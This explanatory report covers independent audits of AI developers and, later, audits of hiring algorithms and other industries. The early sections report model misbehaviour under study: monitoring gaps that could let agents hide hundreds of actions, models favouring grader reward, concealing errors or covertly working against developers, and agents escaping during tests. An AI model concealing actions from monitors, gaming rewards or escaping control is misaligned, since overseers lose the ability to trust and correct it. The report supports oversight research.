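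METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* moved the focus from single models to the companies. Each participating company provided its most capable internal model and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public report that included private details only with the companies' approval. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a product launch, so it can cover a dangerous model that never goes on sale.

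CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a further step, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany them and kept the devices they used on its premises. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it.

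This is the best evidence so far that access of this kind exposes hazards. OpenAI relies on that monitoring to stop an agent before it does damage, so a gap in it weakens a safeguard the company would cite in a safety case. But nobody gave the same three weeks to a team without access, or to OpenAI's own engineers, so the exercise can't show how much of the result came from inside access. The findings also apply to the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards. The researchers had not checked the fixes, so a follow-up audit should begin by checking them.

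OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive information and not to disclose the removals on their own authority.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Embedded assessors work on a company's premises and use some of its internal systems but are employed by another organisation.

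| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Partly trained versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
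| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Internal models and systems, in less detail than the others have announced | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

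Apollo Research will examine the four claims about subversion that OpenAI's safety cases need. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on earlier work by the two organisations, which found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over what users ask for. Training records could show whether this is happening again. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to see the rewards that models earned alongside their written reasoning, and to question partly trained versions. If a model earned a high reward just after writing that it would hide an error, Apollo would have direct evidence that training encouraged concealment. A test of the finished model could reveal that it hides errors, but probably not what caused it to do so.

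OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it looks bad. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has agreed to the same rule for redactions and can explain how each redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims, including whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

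METR will be free to set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run. Suppose the run produced ten million transcripts, and METR read 3,000 chosen at random without finding any misbehaviour. By the 3/n bound, as many as 10,000 of the ten million could still contain misbehaviour. METR therefore also plans searches and experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. These are more likely to find a rare problem, although they can't show how common it is. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitors.

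Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will start in early December 2026 and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report each request and OpenAI's decision. Transluce must first take any dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If that is not enough, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

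That arrangement lets findings reach the board without relying on the managers whose work is under review. This matters more because of the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the directors will learn of it but the public will not, even though the model may be more capable than any on sale.

Goodfire's assignment may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering support than to an audit. Goodfire's researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations to explain its behaviour. They will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct faults, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of their findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

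None of the four appears to have published findings from this phase by the end of November. Transluce's six-week pilot, starting in early December, would run into January 2027, and Transluce hopes to follow it with a deeper assessment.

### Which employees may talk

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story from Boise State Public Radio, reports that many safety researchers said these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its own pilot falls short, and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

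The sharpest complaints are about access to employees and their messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

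Suppose five of a company's 500 technical staff know that managers overruled a serious objection. An assessor who interviews 20 random staff has a little under a one in five chance of reaching any of them. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be zero, even if nobody lies. An assessor could do much better by letting staff come forward in private, but employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to do so if the assessor has to notify the employer first. Access to internal messages would also help, because an assessor could search them for the objection without knowing whom to ask.

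Even if an employee is willing to talk, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A refusal would not prove the employee right, but readers would at least know what to question OpenAI about.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims being examined. This fairly describes Apollo's access to training records, but it doesn't address the complaint about interviews, because assessors who want to learn what they have overlooked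 can't specify in advance whom they need to meet.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also wrote that OpenAI wanted to abandon an awkward promise quietly.

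In the NPR report, OpenAI defends the programme but gives no reason for the dismissals. The employees' worries about evaluators therefore don't establish why they lost their jobs. An auditor could investigate the dismissals by interviewing all three employees, reading the decision records and comparing how the company treated other staff who had raised similar concerns. None of the four announced assignments includes that work.

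### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic had started its own programme a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

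Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

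METR's position at Anthropic is clearly stronger than at OpenAI, where it has one training run to examine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic's leaders have encouraged staff to work directly with the METR team and compare the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison makes the programme look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have much narrower terms than METR. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

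METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to assurance level 2, since the team can check what managers say against internal systems. OpenAI's pilots go deeper than most earlier outside testing, but each covers a small part of the company. Neither company's assessors could rule out deliberate deception.

### Who pays, selects and publishes

Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR is funded by donations and public money, including funds from the UK's AI Security Institute, and takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. It does accept computing credits, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, and a charity that can't afford to run large models without them still depends on the companies to some extent.

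Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A critical report on a leading model could make those businesses hesitate, so a buyer who reads Faculty's findings should ask who approved them. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

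The companies' power to select the assessors is harder to offset. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided whom to invite, and OpenAI must also approve the individuals whom Transluce sends. Screening for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, but evaluators who want another invitation may soften their reports without being asked. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic". Goodfire's case is unusual because, as The Information reported, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may hope for another offer.

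Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditor and company. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but its terms vary from one assessor to the next. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the programme for this variation. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Assessors need different access for different questions, but there is no obvious reason for their rights to publish and to interview staff in private to vary. METR has proposed that developers grant both rights.

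Assessors' publication rights have improved quickly. In June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer's monitoring exercise, the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions without approval. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Readers may still have to trust an assessor's judgement because they get a conclusion without the evidence behind it. These rights come from contracts the companies chose to sign, and either could offer worse terms next year.

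### Hazards outside the scopes

Before Apollo Research signed, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggested that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, and cautioned that the work may achieve little if companies give its findings no weight in their decisions. Apollo's own assignment follows the suggestion to test specific claims, but an audit organised this way may miss hazards about which the company makes no claim.

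OpenAI says that its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That leaves out several of the hazards that tests, trials and accident investigations have already exposed:

| Hazard | What the four scopes cover | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape during a test unrelated to METR's chosen run | Apollo may see some cases, for agreed models and periods | Transcripts and incident records from all runs |
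| Staff receive a serious alert but let the work continue | METR's second assessment may show whether monitors raise the alert | Times from alert to pause, the on-call workload, and who has the power to stop a run |
| The victim of a breach learns of it months later | Nothing announced | Dates of discovery and notification for every incident |
| Someone steals a model | Nothing announced | Security tests and access logs |
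| A person with a dangerous illness asks the chatbot and stays at home | Nothing announced | Trials with patients, complaints and records of use |

Anthropic's arrangement probably covers the second and third rows better, because METR can report on incidents and practices there. It covers the last row poorly, because METR cannot access customer data. Privacy is a good reason for that restriction, but METR will have to use complaints, surveys or records that Anthropic has stripped of personal details to study harm to users.

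There are good reasons to start with narrow questions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation that make the results harder to interpret. A team of six that tried to examine everything at OpenAI in four months would probably produce a vague report. Apollo's four claims are at least specific enough for evidence to contradict them.

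Some of the missing evidence wouldn't require a wider test. For example, the time between an alert and a decision to pause is logged, and an assessor already on site could ask for it. If Transluce gets the broader access it expects for its 2027 follow-up, it could request every severe alert since OpenAI promised its 30-minute limit, note how long each took to resolve, and interview the people on duty for the slowest ten.

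## Surveys and field studies of AI audits

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic have barely started, so it is too early to tell from their work whether audits make AI systems safer. Older audit rules have produced more evidence. Researchers can check whether an audit took place, whether faults were then corrected, and whether fewer people were harmed. Nearly all research on AI audits examines whether the audits took place and what they contained.

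The most closely studied rule is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It applies to certain automated tools that help employers choose job applicants or promote staff. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, and repeat the audit every year. The employer must also publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

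### What a bias audit measures

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

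US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires an employer with a bad result to publish it. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that publication was expected to help applicants avoid unfair employers, and that employers would want to stay out of trouble with the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. The threat from that agency has since weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a retreat from federal cases based on unequal outcomes, although applicants can still sue (Mondaq, *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*).

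An auditor who started from hazards would ask how a hiring system could exclude people who could do the job. The table shows a hypothetical video-interview tool that scores 100 men and 100 women. Forty people in each group could do the job well.

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score above the median (the law's measure) | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
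| Applicants among the top 20 scores, whom the employer interviews | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Capable applicants who score above the median | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0.56 |

The employer interviews four times as many men as women, and a capable woman is five times as likely as a capable man to score below the median, yet the published audit would show a perfect score of 1.00.

Now suppose that ten of the applicants, five men and five women, are deaf, and that the tool scores all ten below the median because it can't interpret their speech. The ratio for sex is still 1.00, and the law doesn't require a ratio for disability or age. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint alleging that a video-interview tool had discriminated against a deaf Indigenous applicant. A man over 40 is suing the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections, many within hours.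 Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that a tool can disadvantage older people without data on their age, for example by using graduation year.

The ratio also doesn't measure how recruiters use the scores. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would probably have ratios close to 1.00 for every large group, even though it would turn away capable people at random.

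### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers. In total, they found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both.

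Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it, so these figures are not compliance rates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters give the output too little weight for the law to apply, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

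The sample covered employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count of published audits. Of the 26 companies that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Whether this change helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters choose without the tools.

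### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but only about 2% of them had reports in the collection.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible, but either one alone could give a reader the wrong impression. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 and each audit contains 30 independent ratios, about half of all audits will contain at least one below 0.8.

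Both figures come from audits that employers chose to publish. In a companion study to Wright's, Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry. Some said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may have advised against publishing because the fine for not doing so is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why.

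Missing data make the published ratios less certain. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 20 are women the tool rejected, the women's rate is 45 out of 120, and the ratio drops to 0.75. If all 20 are women it advanced, the ratio rises to 1.08. Of the published audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. The share falls to 28% if those applicants resemble the others.

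Some audits contained no real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit tests the lottery described above, so a ratio near 1.00 gives no information about the tool. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

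The audits also give almost no information about whether anyone corrected a fault. The researchers could find a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even when both reports were available, they usually didn't show whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better ratio could come from a better tool or from a different set of applicants.

Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which brought the complaint about the deaf applicant, but the team has published its data and code for others to check. Some of the firms that sell these audits also see problems with them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software that automates the audit for their company, Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper on the work, lists the data, the groups covered and the ratio among the parts of the law that need attention.

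### The city's enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool was involved, let alone whether it should have been audited, so the lack of complaints isn't evidence of fair hiring.

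In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the first two years of New York City's Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial compliance guide. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) attributes the gap to the department's review criteria, which suggests that the department could have found many of the problems without new powers. The department had also not tested whether complaints to the city's helpline reached it, and had made little use of the city's technical experts.

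The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspectors will probably find more missing audits, but they won't change what the ratio measures. Newer hiring laws in Illinois and Connecticut require notices about AI but no bias audit.

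### What auditors and developers say

Surveys can cover auditing work that companies never publish. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommend mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a formal way to evaluate auditors. They also want auditors to consider real-world harm and involve the people most likely to suffer it.

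Even if everyone who answered the survey was in the catalogue, about two-thirds of the people listed did not take part. Auditors also benefit from laws that require audits, so their support for such laws is weak evidence that the laws work. Their accounts of obstacles are more useful, especially when other sources agree. The New York auditors in Groves's study had trouble getting data from employers and vendors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) also names restricted access as a frequent obstacle, along with disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

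For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed more than 400 audit tools. Many of the tools help people evaluate a system, but few help them discover harms or get an organisation to act on a finding. Auditors may therefore do the most work on the model, where the tools are best.

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, then showed them two safety engineering methods, FMEA and STPA. The participants' existing practices were disjointed and inconsistent. Their reactions suggested that the two methods could provide some structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Rismani and colleagues later cited this study, among others, when observing that people in the same company often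 identify and reduce harms without coordinating.

These were first reactions to methods that most AI developers don't use. People who agree to a long interview about ethical risks probably care about them more than their colleagues do, so practice elsewhere may be worse. Several researchers have also applied STPA to AI themselves. The interviews can help explain why companies rarely use hazard analysis, but they can't show how many companies use it or whether it prevents harm.

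### Audits that led to corrections

The clearest evidence that companies correct their systems after an audit comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial systems often misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

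This comparison suggests that naming the companies publicly put useful pressure on them. It wasn't a controlled experiment, so the three companies may have differed from the other two in other ways. The second audit also reused the first audit's photographs, which the companies could have prepared for, and nobody measured whether fewer women were harmed.

Until 2023, a Dutch government agency used an algorithm to decide which students to investigate for misusing a housing grant. Journalists first reported that most of the students accused had a migration background, and audits then confirmed that the process had treated this group unequally. The government apologised and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. The audits provided documented grounds for the compensation, but it came years after many of the students had lost their grants.

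The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law by requiring a response to bad findings. It requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them from large accountancy firms. For each duty, such as assessing risks to children, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify rejecting any of them.

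Researchers can therefore count the promised corrections and check the next year's report to see whether the platform made them. However, the platform pays the auditor and may remove confidential information from the report before publication. A platform may also make a correction for reasons other than the audit, such as a regulator's investigation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, after an investigation it had opened in 2023, before any of these audits existed.

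To find out whether the audits reduce harm, researchers would need to measure an outcome, such as how often teenagers see videos that encourage self-harm, before and after a platform responds to a finding, and compare the change with that on platforms that had no such finding. No study appears to have done this. A good comparison group would be hard to find because the Act covers every platform of this size.

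### Evidence that harm fell

Workplace safety audits have a longer record, some of which covers injuries, and it also shows how audits fail. Mökander warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and may increase danger by making people feel safe. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae give evidence of this in *Audit masquerade* (2024), which found that the corrective actions following safety audits mostly dealt with paperwork rather than the hazards themselves. A company may therefore close all its audit findings on time without fixing a hazard such as a missing machine guard.

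The strongest evidence of benefit comes from government inspections, which differ from most audits because inspectors don't need an invitation and can impose fines. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator didn't choose. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell 26% more.

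Penalties may be an important part of this effect. Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at Pennsylvania manufacturers fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a fine, but found no such effect after inspections without a fine. The regulator didn't impose fines at random, so the workplaces it fined may have had more room to improve.

Private audits can also reduce harm if the auditors' incentives are right. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.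 These auditors reported more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

None of these experiments involved AI. A broken machine guard is also easier to see than a biased score, so an AI inspection might have a smaller effect than a factory inspection. But researchers could run a similar experiment on hiring, where they already measure discrimination by sending employers matched applications from invented people. In one famous study that Mökander describes, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. New York could list employers that use automated hiring tools, inspect a random half of them, and have researchers send matched applications to all of them before the inspections and again a year later. This method could test résumé screening but not video interviews, and the results would reflect recruiters' decisions as well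 as the software's. The researchers could vary age and signs of disability as well as race and sex, and wouldn't need to rely on any employer's published ratio.
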